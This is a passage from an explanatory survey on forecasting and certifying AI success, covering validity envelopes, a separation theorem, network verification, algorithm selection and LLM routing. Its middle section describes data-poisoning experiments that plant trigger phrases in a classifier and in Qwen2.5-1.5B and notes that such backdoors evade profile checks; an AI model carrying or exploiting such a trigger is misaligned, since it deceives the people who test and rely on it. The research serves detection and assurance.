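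Young therefore replaces the usual two categories with three: irreducible uncertainty, uncertainty that more data from the same source would reduce, and uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would reduce. To take an extreme case, a fleet tested only in summer could have the third kind of uncertainty about snow. Young also shows that uncertainty eventually falls if even a small share of records comes from the missing region. But n records reduce it by almost nothing unless that share is at least about 1/n, so the fleet's records would need to include about one snowy journey or more, however many summer journeys there were.

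### The validity envelope

Zhou and colleagues define a system's validity envelope as the largest part of the ecosystem in which expected validity is at least ω and the predictor's expected loss is at most σ. An operator chooses ω and σ. The limit on loss matters because an operator who can't tell good journeys from bad ones has little basis for relying on the forecasts.

Because both conditions apply to averages, the envelope can include cases where the system will probably fail. For the seventh car, with the decision tree as its predictor, ω = 0.9 and σ = 0.05, all the routes with no hazard or two hazards qualify easily. But the envelope is the largest qualifying set, and the operator can add about 15% of the one-hazard routes before average success falls to 90%. The car would fail on three-quarters of the added routes.

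Another weakness of the formula is that it computes expected validity from the predictor's forecasts instead of actual results. Suppose a predictor forecasts 1 for the 80% of journeys that succeed and 0.5 for the 20% that fail. Its average forecast is 0.9 and its Brier score is 0.05, so these journeys meet both conditions even though only 80% of them succeed.

Zhou and colleagues also describe a simpler rule that accepts a case only if its own forecast reaches a threshold τ. With τ = 0.9, the seventh car would take only the routes on which it always arrives. If the predictor is well calibrated, at least a share τ of the accepted cases will succeed on average. This seems a better rule for safety, because it rejects any journey with a poor forecast, even when the average is good. It still depends on calibration, which the operator has to check under the conditions of use.

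### Success against predictability

Minimising ℚ alone would be a mistake, because a system that always fails has a perfect score. If the family includes constant forecasts, ℚ can't exceed 𝕍(1 − 𝕍), which is greatest at a success rate of 50%. Replacing the router that always picks the fourth department with the one that always picks the first raises success from 15% to 35%, but also raises the frequency-only score from 0.1275 to 0.2275. Above 50%, a higher success rate lowers this limit. A system that succeeds 95% of the time can't score worse than 0.0475, even if nobody can predict which cases will fail.

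Two systems with different success rates are therefore hard to compare by ℚ alone. Zhou and colleagues propose plotting success against predictability and looking for systems that no other system beats on both. They mention two entries in a competition for software agents, where "Sparklemotion" was more accurate and "Juohmaru" was much more predictable. They suggest that Juohmaru could be preferable on such a plot, but the plot alone can't show which is better because each entry is ahead on one axis.

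The choice depends on how bad a failure is and whether the user can decline a case. Suppose one car succeeds on 70% of journeys, with the same chance on every route, while another succeeds on 62.5% and an assessor correctly predicts every result. Count each success as a gain of 1, each failure as a loss of c, and each declined journey as 0. Sending the first car every time yields an average of 0.7 − 0.3c per request, while sending the second only when it will succeed yields 0.625. The second car is therefore better when c is above 0.25, meaning that the loss from a failure is more than a quarter of the gain from a success.

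If the operator has to attempt every journey, as an ambulance service might, the first car is better no matter how bad a failure would be. Forecasts would then be useful only for preparing a backup.

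## Mathematical limits on testing from outside

Choosing between two cars by their expected gains requires test records, which cover only the conditions in which somebody tested the cars. In the preprint *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove that even unlimited records of this kind can miss a serious fault. Their result, which they call the **separation theorem**, is that two models can agree on every measure that testers compute from inputs, correct labels and outputs, yet work differently inside and differ in accuracy once conditions change.

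The theorem covers accuracy, calibration, the Brier score and any other quantity that depends only on the joint distribution of inputs, labels and outputs in testing. It also covers the unpredictability measure ℚ when its predictors are given only a system's inputs. More test cases from the same source don't help, as in Young's example of the two regions.

### Two programs that agree on every test

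The proof uses an input that is always zero in testing. Suppose engineers have two programs, A and B, for deciding whether a delivery robot drives on or stops. Both programs receive three inputs:

- x₁ is the share of the pavement ahead that looks clear, from 0 to 1.
- x₂ is the closeness of the nearest obstacle, from 0 (far away) to 1 (touching).
- v is 1 if a sensor detects ice and 0 otherwise.

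The robot drives on if the program's score is above zero. The scores are:

- Program A: 3x₁ − 4x₂
- Program B: 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 12v

The engineers test both programs in summer, when v is always 0. On a fairly clear path with x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, both programs score 1.2 and the robot drives on. On a blocked path with x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.9, both score −2.4 and it stops. The extra term adds nothing in any test, so the two programs always produce exactly the same score.

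In winter, the same blocked path may be icy. Program A still scores it −2.4, but Program B adds 12 for the ice, scores it 9.6 and drives the robot into the obstacle. Because Program A's score can't fall below −4, Program B drives on whenever there is ice. If 40% of winter paths are icy, half of those are blocked, and Program A always decides correctly, then Program B will be right on only 80% of winter paths.

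Shakhovska and colleagues describe the internal difference by sensitivity, which is how much the score changes when one input changes slightly. Ignoring signs, the sensitivities are 3, 4 and 0 for Program A and 3, 4 and 12 for Program B. A model's fidelity is the cosine of the angle between its list and a reference list, here Program A's. Program A therefore has a fidelity of 1, while Program B's is

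(3 × 3 + 4 × 4 + 0 × 12) / (5 × 13) = 25/65 ≈ 0.38.

A large enough weight on the ice sensor would bring this arbitrarily close to 0. In a simulated check, Shakhovska and colleagues gave a weight of 8 to a column that was always zero in testing. The original and altered models were both 82.4% accurate in testing, with the same calibration error. But the altered model's fidelity was 0.19, and its accuracy fell to 40.9% when the column became active.

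Fidelity doesn't show which model is better, though. A Program C that subtracted 12v would make the robot always stop on ice. It would have the same fidelity as Program B, 0.38, because the proof's definition uses absolute values, even though the robot would never drive into anything on ice. If ice makes every path dangerous, Program C corrects an error in the reference. The engineers can see from the weights that ice affects a program's output, but they need to know something about ice to judge whether it should.

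### Rare inputs and unusual tests

Few inputs are zero in every test, so Shakhovska and colleagues also give an approximate version. They state that if the extra input has a variance of at most ε² in testing, the difference between the two models on every test measure shrinks to zero with ε, while the difference in fidelity remains. This can't hold for every measure. For example, a measure of whether the robot ever hits an obstacle on ice changes from no to yes however rare ice is. But the claim is reasonable for averages such as accuracy. In their simulation, coverage (how often a model's set of candidate labels includes the correct one) differed by less than 0.005 for ε up to 0.1, while the fidelity gap stayed near 0.4.

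Suppose that one in 1,000 of the robot's test paths is icy and half of the icy ones are blocked. Program B then makes one extra mistake per 2,000 paths on average. In a test of 1,000 paths, there is a 61% chance that it makes no extra mistakes and has the same record of successes and failures as Program A. The engineers would need to test about 6,000 paths for a 95% chance of seeing at least one extra mistake.

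Shakhovska and colleagues call the theorem an existence result. It shows that such a pair of models is possible, but they don't claim that deployed models typically contain a dormant input. They compare a dormant input to a planted trigger or a sensor that becomes active only under stress. They also limit the theorem to what testers can certify before conditions change, so it doesn't cover a monitor that observes deployment data. Such a monitor could stop the robot whenever an input took a value that never occurred in testing. This would prevent all of Program B's winter failures without access to the weights, but it would refuse 40% of winter paths.

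Shakhovska and colleagues go too far, however, in saying that detecting the fault beforehand requires reading the model's structure. An engineer who can choose the inputs could set v to 1 and watch Program B's robot drive towards a wall. This test is purely behavioural, and the theorem doesn't rule it out because it covers only testing on a distribution that never includes that input. They also conclude that, under the theorem's restrictions on information, customers without access to a closed commercial model's internals can't certify it against this kind of failure in advance. In practice, though, many of these customers can send whatever queries they like too.

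The difficulty is knowing which queries to send. Trying both values of one sensor is easy, but if a language model misbehaves only after a particular five-word phrase, and its vocabulary has 50,000 words, there are about 3 × 10²³ phrases to try. Access to the model's internals is much more attractive when the search is that large.

### Access to internals and explanation

Shakhovska and colleagues' "explanation certificate" is a test of the sensitivity profile, which need not make sense to anyone, although the preprint's title makes the stronger claim that explanations themselves need certifying. In one of their main experiments, a classifier predicts from the text of a Telegram message whether people will forward it widely. It uses 6,000 features, each a short run of characters, so its profile is a list of 6,000 numbers. A program can compare that list with an earlier one and issue or refuse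 the certificate without anyone understanding either list.

Complete access to a network does not guarantee an explanation that people can understand. Schuster and Boge describe a trade-off between faithfulness and ease of understanding. The most faithful explanation of a network is a complete description of it, which is too complex for people to understand, and simplifying it means leaving out detail. An inspector with the network's weights has the complete description. She may be able to compute useful things from it, or train a predictor on the network's internal activity, and still be unable to say why the network does what it does.

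The Telegram experiments also show that a structural measure can be less useful than it sounds. Shakhovska and colleagues simulated an attacker who plants a rare phrase in widely forwarded training messages, so that the classifier learns to associate the phrase with popularity. When 80% of those messages contained the phrase, adding it to unpopular messages made the classifier mislabel 88% of them, up from 28% without poisoning. Accuracy on similarly poisoned validation data rose from 73% to 89%, because the phrase made the task easier. The profile's drift from its reference (1 minus fidelity) rose from 0.10 to 0.18.

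They present this as a failure that showed up only in the explanations. Yet their own limit for acceptable drift is 0.20, so even the most heavily poisoned classifier would have passed. A clean classifier trained on 2,400 messages also had a drift of 0.18. The individual features were more revealing, since half of the twenty whose influence increased most came from the planted phrase. An inspector could work out what had happened from that list, which suggests that explanation was useful here in a way that the drift figure was not.

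With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, even the structural check failed to detect the attack. Poisoning a fifth of one class of training messages raised the trigger's success rate from 39% to 99%, while coverage on clean messages barely changed. The sensitivity profile didn't reveal the trigger either, because Shakhovska and colleagues computed it on clean messages that never contained the phrase. They report this as a limit of their method, and they ran the experiment only once at each level of poisoning. More generally, some hidden behaviours are provably hard to detect even with full access to a model's internals.

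### Proofs about a collision-avoidance network

Engineers can use a network's structure to prove things about it without explaining it. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the positions, headings and speeds of the aircraft and an intruder to either report "clear of conflict" or advise a weak or strong turn to the left or right. An early design stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Developers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total.

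Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no finite set of simulations can rule out errors between the tested points. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) therefore wrote *Reluplex*, a program that can prove that a property holds for every input in a continuous range. They considered such proofs essential for certifying the system. They did not try to interpret the networks, and they described large networks in general as "incomprehensible to humans".

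The program Reluplex works on networks whose nodes output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of earlier values. Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and an output y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). To prove that y never exceeds 1, Reluplex searches for an x that makes y greater than 1. Each of the two nodes either passes its value on or outputs 0, which gives four cases. The network is linear in each case, so algebra gives the largest possible y, which is 1 when exactly one node passes its value on and 0 otherwise. No case contains an x that makes y greater than 1, which proves the property for all infinitely many values of x in the range.

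Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such nodes, so checking every case separately could mean checking 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of this work by starting with values that may break some of the max(0, z) rules, fixing the violations one at a time, and splitting a node into two cases only after repeated fixes. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the nodes was often enough to settle all the others.

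The same approach would expose Program B. Suppose the engineers require the robot to stop whenever x₂ is at least 0.9. Program A's score is then at most 3 − 3.6 = −0.6, which proves the property. For Program B, the search finds a counterexample with v = 1, even if nobody suspected the ice sensor. But if the engineers state the property only for paths without ice, Program B will pass.

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, including these:

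| Situation | Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder | The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold (low scores are better) | 45 | Proof for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| Distant, much slower intruder | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proof for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead (two versions) | The advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proof for all 42 |
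| Intruder near and approaching from the left | The advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proof |
| Large vertical separation | The advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | The advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample |

The 35 counterexamples were acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, so the property was wrong. The counterexample in the last row was a real discrepancy between a network and the original table. Simulations had already revealed it, and retraining was due to correct it.

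Proving each of these properties also doesn't prove that aircraft won't collide. Each property concerns one output of one network, while a collision depends on a series of outputs and on how the aircraft moves in between. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed the networks and the aircraft together. It assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. Even so, it found encounters that began at a safe distance and ended with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and with no vertical separation.

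Bak and Tran's method doesn't use the networks' weights. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks, which left a finite number of possible inputs. They then worked backwards from collisions, running the networks on each rounded state that could have come one second earlier. When a path led back to a safe starting distance, they refined the grid until they found a collision in the unrounded system. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they could prove the rounded system safe. This is a proof by exhaustive testing from outside, and the separation theorem doesn't rule it out because the tests cover every possible input. It is practical only when a system has few inputs, as many control systems do.

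Scale is the other main limit. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The proofs for the table's first row took about 110 hours of computing. The program also used rounded arithmetic, so its results were not strictly guaranteed to be sound.

Researchers now compare verification tools in a yearly competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 sets of benchmark problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the seventh competition again compared tools for speed and scalability on standard hardware. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a framework for convolutional networks, a type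 common in image recognition, and still cites the ACAS Xu results as a sign of Reluplex's potential for real-world networks. But faster tools won't solve the problem of specifying what a network should do. "Never advise a strong turn" translates easily into inequalities about a network's outputs, but "give sound legal advice" has no obvious translation.

### Explanations that shorten a proof

Verification doesn't need an explanation, but a good explanation can greatly reduce the computation it takes. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. These transformers are a simple form of the architecture behind language models. On average, they were right on 99.92% of possible inputs.

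Gross and colleagues examined the weights and found that these networks attend much more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, while its position in the sequence hardly matters. The researchers used this account to write proofs, each of which computes a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights. A proof has to use the worst case for any part of the network it doesn't explain.

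| Proof | What it uses | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Only the outputs, for all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The network's division into separate paths, and the small effect of position | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also the account of attention and copying | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, cruder version | The same account, without allowing for parts that barely vary | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

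The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force because it only checks sequences with at most three different numbers. For example, it replaces (5, 20, 41, 12) with simpler sequences that have the same largest and last numbers, such as (5, 5, 41, 12) and (20, 20, 41, 12). Gross and colleagues prove that if a network of this kind is right on all the simpler sequences, it must be right on the original too.

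The two sub-cubic proofs take about the same amount of computation, but the one that makes better use of the explanation of the network guarantees twice the accuracy. Gross and colleagues also compared networks using proofs that assume attention depends only on a number's size. The more closely a network fit this assumption, the higher the guarantee tended to be, even for proofs of the same length. In the clearest case, the fit explained 41% of the variation in the guarantee. Research on explanations rarely shows such a measurable benefit from a more faithful explanation.

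However, understanding the network saved computation without giving greater certainty. The brute-force proof uses no such understanding and gives the best guarantee in the table. Understanding becomes valuable when there are too many inputs to check, as there would be with twenty numbers instead of four (about 10³⁶ possible inputs).

It is unclear whether the method can work on networks of practical size. The networks in the study had a single layer and lacked components that ordinary language models have, and Gross and colleagues say their proofs led to no really new insights. The most serious obstacle they found is that small unexplained errors accumulate in the proof. Simplifying each of the four matrices that determine attention introduced only a small error, but the proof had to assume that these errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders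 of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a real network.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general way to grade mechanistic explanations and cites further work on the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). A researcher would turn each explanation into a proof, then compare the proofs by length and by the accuracy they guarantee. A short proof with a high guarantee is strong evidence that the explanation captures what the network does. A low guarantee is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be wrong, or it may be mostly right with small errors that accumulated in the proof.

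## Meta-learning: choosing methods by past performance

A manager choosing among several models of robot for a job needs to know how they compare on that job. A guarantee for one network doesn't provide that comparison. The computer scientist John Rice gave this selection problem its standard form in 1976.

### Rice's algorithm selection problem

Rice's framework, as the survey *Algorithm Selection for Search* (2012) presents it, has four components:

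- a set of problems, of which x is one
- features f(x), which are measurable properties of x
- a set of algorithms, of which A is one
- the performance p(A, x) of algorithm A on problem x, such as its running time

The task is to find a mapping from a problem's features to the algorithm likely to perform best on it. *Algorithm Selection*, a page by the research network COSEAL, defines "best" as the best expected performance over problems drawn from a stated distribution. A selector that works well on one collection of problems may therefore work poorly on another.

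For example, a satisfiability (SAT) problem is a list of conditions, called clauses, on variables that can be true or false. A solver must find values that meet every clause or prove that there are none. Suppose an engineer has timed two solvers on many past problems and fitted an equation to each, with t in seconds:

- Solver A: log₁₀ t = 0.2n + 0.5r − 2b
- Solver B: log₁₀ t = 0.1n + 0.5r + b

The three features are the number of variables in hundreds (n), the number of clauses per variable (r), and the share of clauses that contain only two variables (b).

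| Problem | n | r | b | Predicted time, A | Predicted time, B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 0.1 | 63 s | 40 s | B |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 10 s | 100 s | A |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.1 | 631 s | 398 s | B |

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that A is the better choice whenever b is greater than n/30. The number of clauses per variable, r, affects both solvers equally, so it drops out. An engineer who had never measured r could still choose correctly every time, even though her time estimates might be wrong by a factor of ten. If she can wait only five minutes, neither solver will finish problem 3, but the mapping still returns B.

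The rule "b is greater than n/30" is also easy to read. According to the survey, some researchers have preferred an easily understood selection model that performs well over the one that performs best. Such a rule explains why the selector chose A, but not why A is fast on those problems.

### Two meanings of "meta-learning"

In the early 1990s, machine-learning researchers recognised that a program could learn Rice's mapping from past results. *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on meta-learning for algorithm selection* (2009) describes how they developed this idea into meta-learning, focusing on predicting which learning algorithm would do well on a classification problem. The same approach can choose an algorithm's settings for a new dataset.

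In its other common meaning, meta-learning is training one model on many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new task from a few examples. A delivery robot trained this way in fifty districts might need only a handful of deliveries to adjust to the fifty-first. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), which discusses such models as accounts of human thinking, calls their lack of interpretability perhaps their biggest drawback. Researchers can study how the models behave, but training doesn't produce a formula that they can inspect.

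A model that adapts quickly is a new base system, and someone would still have to forecast where it will succeed. The comparison with predictability therefore uses the first meaning of meta-learning, which is choosing among methods by their past results.

### SATzilla

SATzilla (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) is the classic system for choosing a solver for each problem. Its seven solvers had very different strengths. Kcnfs06 solved 81% of randomly generated problems within 20 minutes but only 13% of industrial ones, while Eureka solved 40% of the random problems and 84% of the industrial ones.

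SATzilla first runs one or two solvers for a few seconds each, which solves many easy problems. It then computes 48 features, including the number of clauses and the progress of a quick trial search. For each main solver, a regression model fitted to past runs predicts the logarithm of the running time, and SATzilla runs the solver with the lowest prediction. If that solver crashes, SATzilla runs the next best. If the features take more than a minute to compute, it uses a backup solver its developers chose in advance.

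In the 2007 SAT Competition, which attracted more than 30 solvers, versions of SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze. On a mixed test set, SATzilla took 159 seconds of processor time on average, compared with 389 for the best single solver, and solved 20% more problems within the time limit. These times include the time spent computing the features. The gain was smaller on industrial problems, at about 23%, partly because the features took 14 seconds on average to compute.

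The regression models didn't have to be very accurate for this to work, because choosing the slower of two solvers makes little difference when their running times are close. Xu and colleagues also found that removing a solver could improve the whole system, because it left fewer opportunities for error. Later versions predicted the competition score instead of running time, since the researchers wanted to maximise the score.

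*Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT* (2011) calls SATzilla "rather complex machinery" that is hard to understand or modify. The paper proposes a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the past problems most similar to a new one and picks a solver that did well on them.

### Routing between language models

Routing requests between language models is a version of Rice's algorithm selection problem in which each option has a price. A router picks either the model most likely to answer correctly or the cheapest one that seems good enough.

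*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten routing methods, using 33 models and 21 datasets in all. In a pool of 13 leading models, GPT-5 was the most accurate. At best, routing improved average accuracy by 4% over GPT-5, or matched its accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. Several routers did worse than sending every query to GPT-5. OpenRouter, a commercial service, was 24.7% less accurate, although it chose from a different pool of models that Li and colleagues couldn't change.

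*Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026), a more specialised router, did better on cost. It routes the steps of AI agents that call software tools, where one wrong value can result in the wrong order. A small language model reads the request and estimates the probability that each of eight larger models will produce the correct call. Switchcraft then picks the cheapest model whose probability exceeds a threshold, or abstains if all of them seem likely to fail. It produced correct calls for 78.3% of test queries, compared with 75.6% for the best single model, GPT-5.3-chat, and cost 59% less. Its cost estimates come from measured use because some models with low prices write such long outputs that they cost more overall.

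Savings also depend on the length of the queries that need the expensive model. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, consider a model that costs 25 times as much per token (a short piece of text) as the alternative. If only 2% of queries go to it and all queries are the same length, the total cost falls by a factor of about 17. If those 2% are 100 times longer than the rest, it falls by a factor of only about 1.5.

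The number of failures a router corrects can also be misleading. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) warns that a router may correct many of the usual model's errors but introduce even more new ones. If the usual model answers 75 of 100 queries correctly, a router that corrects 10 of the 25 errors but gets 12 of the other 75 queries wrong lowers the total to 73.

### Average performance or single cases

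These systems count against the claim by Zhou and colleagues that meta-learning relies on average past performance while predictable AI works case by case. Rice's mapping takes a single problem as its input, and SATzilla was already making a separate forecast for each problem in 2007. Zhou and colleagues' own examples of predictable AI include a router that rejects a task if no model is likely to get it right.

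The claim does fit an older practice that Xu and colleagues call "winner-take-all", in which users test every solver on representative problems and always use the one with the best average performance. It also fits much of the traditional work on choosing an algorithm for a whole dataset.

It may also describe what many current routers have learned. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. Even the best were 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points less accurate than an "oracle", an imaginary router that always picks a model with the correct answer if there is one. The routers tended to pick the models that were strongest overall, and they did so about as often on queries that few models could answer as on the full set.

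On a benchmark with nine models, Lu and colleagues also found that 12 of the routers ranked a model that answered correctly above one that didn't 64% to 67% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. A nearest-neighbour router came within 0.35 points of the best method's accuracy on all five benchmarks. Training eight routers on 300,000 queries instead of 23,000 raised their accuracy by only 1.24 points on average and left them 13 points behind the oracle.

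Part of that gap probably can't be closed, because the oracle's score includes lucky guesses. If nine models each guessed independently at a question with four options, at least one would be right about 92% of the time. Lu and colleagues tested for luck by taking the majority result over ten attempts per model, which lowered the oracle's accuracy only from 82.7% to 81.7%. But a model that makes the same lucky guess every time would pass this test. Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers part of each model's answer, which might reveal difficulties that the query alone doesn't.

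The distinction between averages and single cases is therefore one of degree, and depends on how much a selector has learned about individual queries. Selection and assurance differ more sharply in purpose. To choose between models, someone needs to know which is more likely to succeed, while someone responsible for assurance needs to know how likely the chosen model is to succeed and must be free to use none of them.

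### A perfect ranking with useless probabilities

Suppose a firm has two language models, A and B, and receives four equally common kinds of request. Its router gives each model a score meant to be that model's probability of success.

| Kind of request | True chance, A | True chance, B | Router's score, A | Router's score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 85% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 85% | 95% | 0.97 | 0.98 |
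| 3 | 20% | 10% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 10% | 20% | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The router ranks models A and B correctly for every kind of request. It succeeds on 57.5% of requests, compared with 52.5% for either model alone, which is the best possible result from choosing between A and B for each kind. But the chosen model's score is always 0.98, whether its real chance of success is 95% or 20%.

Suppose the firm gains 1 from each success, loses 5 from each failure, and sends a request only if the forecast is at least 90%. The table compares three forecasts for the model the router picks.

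| Forecast | Brier score | Requests sent | Success rate of those sent | Average result per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router's score, always 0.98 | 0.408 | All | 57.5% | −1.55 |
| Overall success rate, always 0.575 | 0.244 | None | – | 0 |
| True chance for each kind, 0.95 or 0.20 | 0.104 | Half | 95% | +0.35 |

The choice between A and B is the same in all three rows, so a test of routing accuracy would not distinguish the rows. The second forecast is perfectly calibrated but can't separate good requests from bad ones. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) points out that a Brier score is low only if forecasts are both calibrated and sharp, meaning close to 0 or 1.

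Calibration alone doesn't help a router much either. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a cheap model that is right 90% of the time, an expensive one that is right 99% of the time, and a router that can't tell queries apart. For every query, the router gives the cheap model a 90% chance of being right, which is perfectly calibrated. But to reach 98% accuracy overall, it must send about 89% of queries to the expensive model. Even if the cheap model costs a twenty-fifth as much, this saves only 11% compared with always using the expensive one.

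A router looking for the cheapest adequate model needs more than a ranking, because it has to compare scores with a threshold. Agarwal and colleagues calibrate each model's scores so that one threshold means the same for all eight models. *UCCI* (2026) similarly converts a model's uncertainty into a calibrated probability of error and proves when a threshold on that probability minimises cost. But Elbakoury and colleagues point out that developers can rescale a router's scores without changing their order and adjust the threshold to match, and every decision will stay the same. A router can therefore choose well even if its scores are not real probabilities.

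Research on selection can also reasonably leave out cases in which every option fails, since no choice would have helped, but these are the cases that matter most for assurance. None of the seven solvers could solve about 32% of the problems collected for SATzilla within the time limit, and Xu and colleagues dropped those problems from the data. Li and colleagues likewise excluded datasets on which all their smaller models did badly.

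Some recent routers include the option of using no model. *RACER* (2026) adds "no model" to the list of candidates and counts it as the correct choice when all the others fail. It sets its threshold on separate calibration data to control the risk of error, which works only if later queries resemble those data.

In Switchcraft's tests, all eight models failed on 14.3% of queries. Switchcraft abstained on 57% of these, and on about 9% of queries overall. It produced correct calls for 78.3% of all queries, so roughly one in seven of the calls it sent was wrong. That error rate may be acceptable to a firm that wants to spend less on models and can check the results. It would be much too high for Agarwal and colleagues' opening example, in which an agent placing a stock-market order gets one value wrong and sells shares that the customer wanted to buy.

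## Benchmark studies that forecast success on single tasks

Switchcraft's errors show how hard it is to forecast success on a single request. Researchers have tested assessors mainly on benchmarks, standard sets of questions with known answers.

These benchmark studies train an assessor on the base system's results to predict whether the system will succeed on a given question. They then check the assessor's forecasts on questions it didn't see in training.

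The choice of held-out questions matters a great deal. If researchers hold back a random tenth, the assessor will have trained on many similar questions. Holding back every question of one kind, or a whole benchmark, is a harder test and closer to what happens when a user brings new work.

### Ranking and calibration

The Brier score combines two qualities that recent studies report separately. The first is ranking, which they measure by **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half.

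Suppose an assessor forecast 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 for three questions that the system got right, and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 for three that it got wrong. Of the nine possible pairs of a success and a failure, the success has the higher forecast in eight, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving all six forecasts would leave the AUROC unchanged, because it depends only on their order.

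The second quality is calibration, which researchers often measure by **expected calibration error** (ECE). They sort the forecasts into bins, find the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the actual success rate, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its bin. For example, an assessor might forecast 0.9 for 60 questions, of which the AI system answers 80% correctly, and 0.3 for 40 questions, of which it answers 35% correctly. The assessor's ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

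An assessor that predicted the system's overall success rate for every question would have an ECE of zero on familiar material, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

### Two early studies

Zhou and colleagues describe two earlier attempts to forecast success on single tasks. In one, researchers compared five ways to forecast whether a software agent would complete a task. They used results from the Animal AI Olympics, a competition in which agents look for rewards in a simulated space.

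| Basis of the forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The more common result, forecast with certainty | 0.453 |
| Success rate of all agents together | 0.248 |
| Each agent's own success rate | 0.176 |
| The agent's identity and three task features | 0.154 |
| The agent's identity and all task features | 0.148 |

The three features were the size of the reward, its distance, and its position along one axis. They worked almost as well as the full set, which suggests that a few well-chosen facts about a task can be enough. But about three-quarters of the improvement from 0.248 to 0.154 came from knowing which agent was competing, so most of the gain reflected differences between strong and weak agents. The rest came from information about the task.

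The other study, also led by Zhou, was on data wrangling, which means putting entries from forms and spreadsheets into a consistent format. The base systems were four versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The assessor estimated each request's chance of success from features of the request, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and details of the model such as its size. If the estimate was below 1%, the system rejected the request without running GPT-3.

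This rule avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. It raised the success rate from 55.2% across all requests to 69.2% among those it accepted. Those figures imply that the rule rejected about 21% of requests and that about 4% of the rejected ones would have succeeded, so the lowest forecasts were slightly too pessimistic. The rule is a good way to avoid running requests that are very likely to fail, but nearly a third of the accepted answers were still wrong, so they aren't safe to use unchecked.

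GPT-3's own confidence predicted its success slightly better than the assessor did. Its Brier scores ranged from 0.096 for the largest version to 0.122 for one of the smaller ones, compared with 0.125 to 0.144 for the assessor. However, a user has to run GPT-3 to obtain its confidence, which removes most of the saving.

### ADeLe's demand scales

Features such as the number of examples in a prompt or the distance to a reward each apply to only one kind of task. ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", describes any written question by how much it demands of whoever answers it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* introduced the method in a preprint in March 2025. *Nature* published the latest version in April 2026, with the same questions, language models and main results. Lexin Zhou and José Hernández-Orallo are the first and last authors of this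 paper and of the case for predictable AI.

ADeLe has 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other minds. Five cover knowledge, from everyday customs to the natural sciences. The last two are atypicality (how unusual a question is) and volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need.

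In one example, Sally looks for her marble where she left it, unaware that Anne has moved it. A question about where Sally will look may require level 4 for understanding minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Volume measures another kind of difficulty. Getting ten simple additions all right is harder than getting one right, but it takes no more quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, assigned levels to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. It followed a written rubric for each scale, with three sample questions for every level. Five people rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on a level for each. GPT-4o's agreement with those levels averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually count 0.7 as good. Other researchers can use the battery to test their own models, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence has a public page for it,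 *ADeLe v1.0*.

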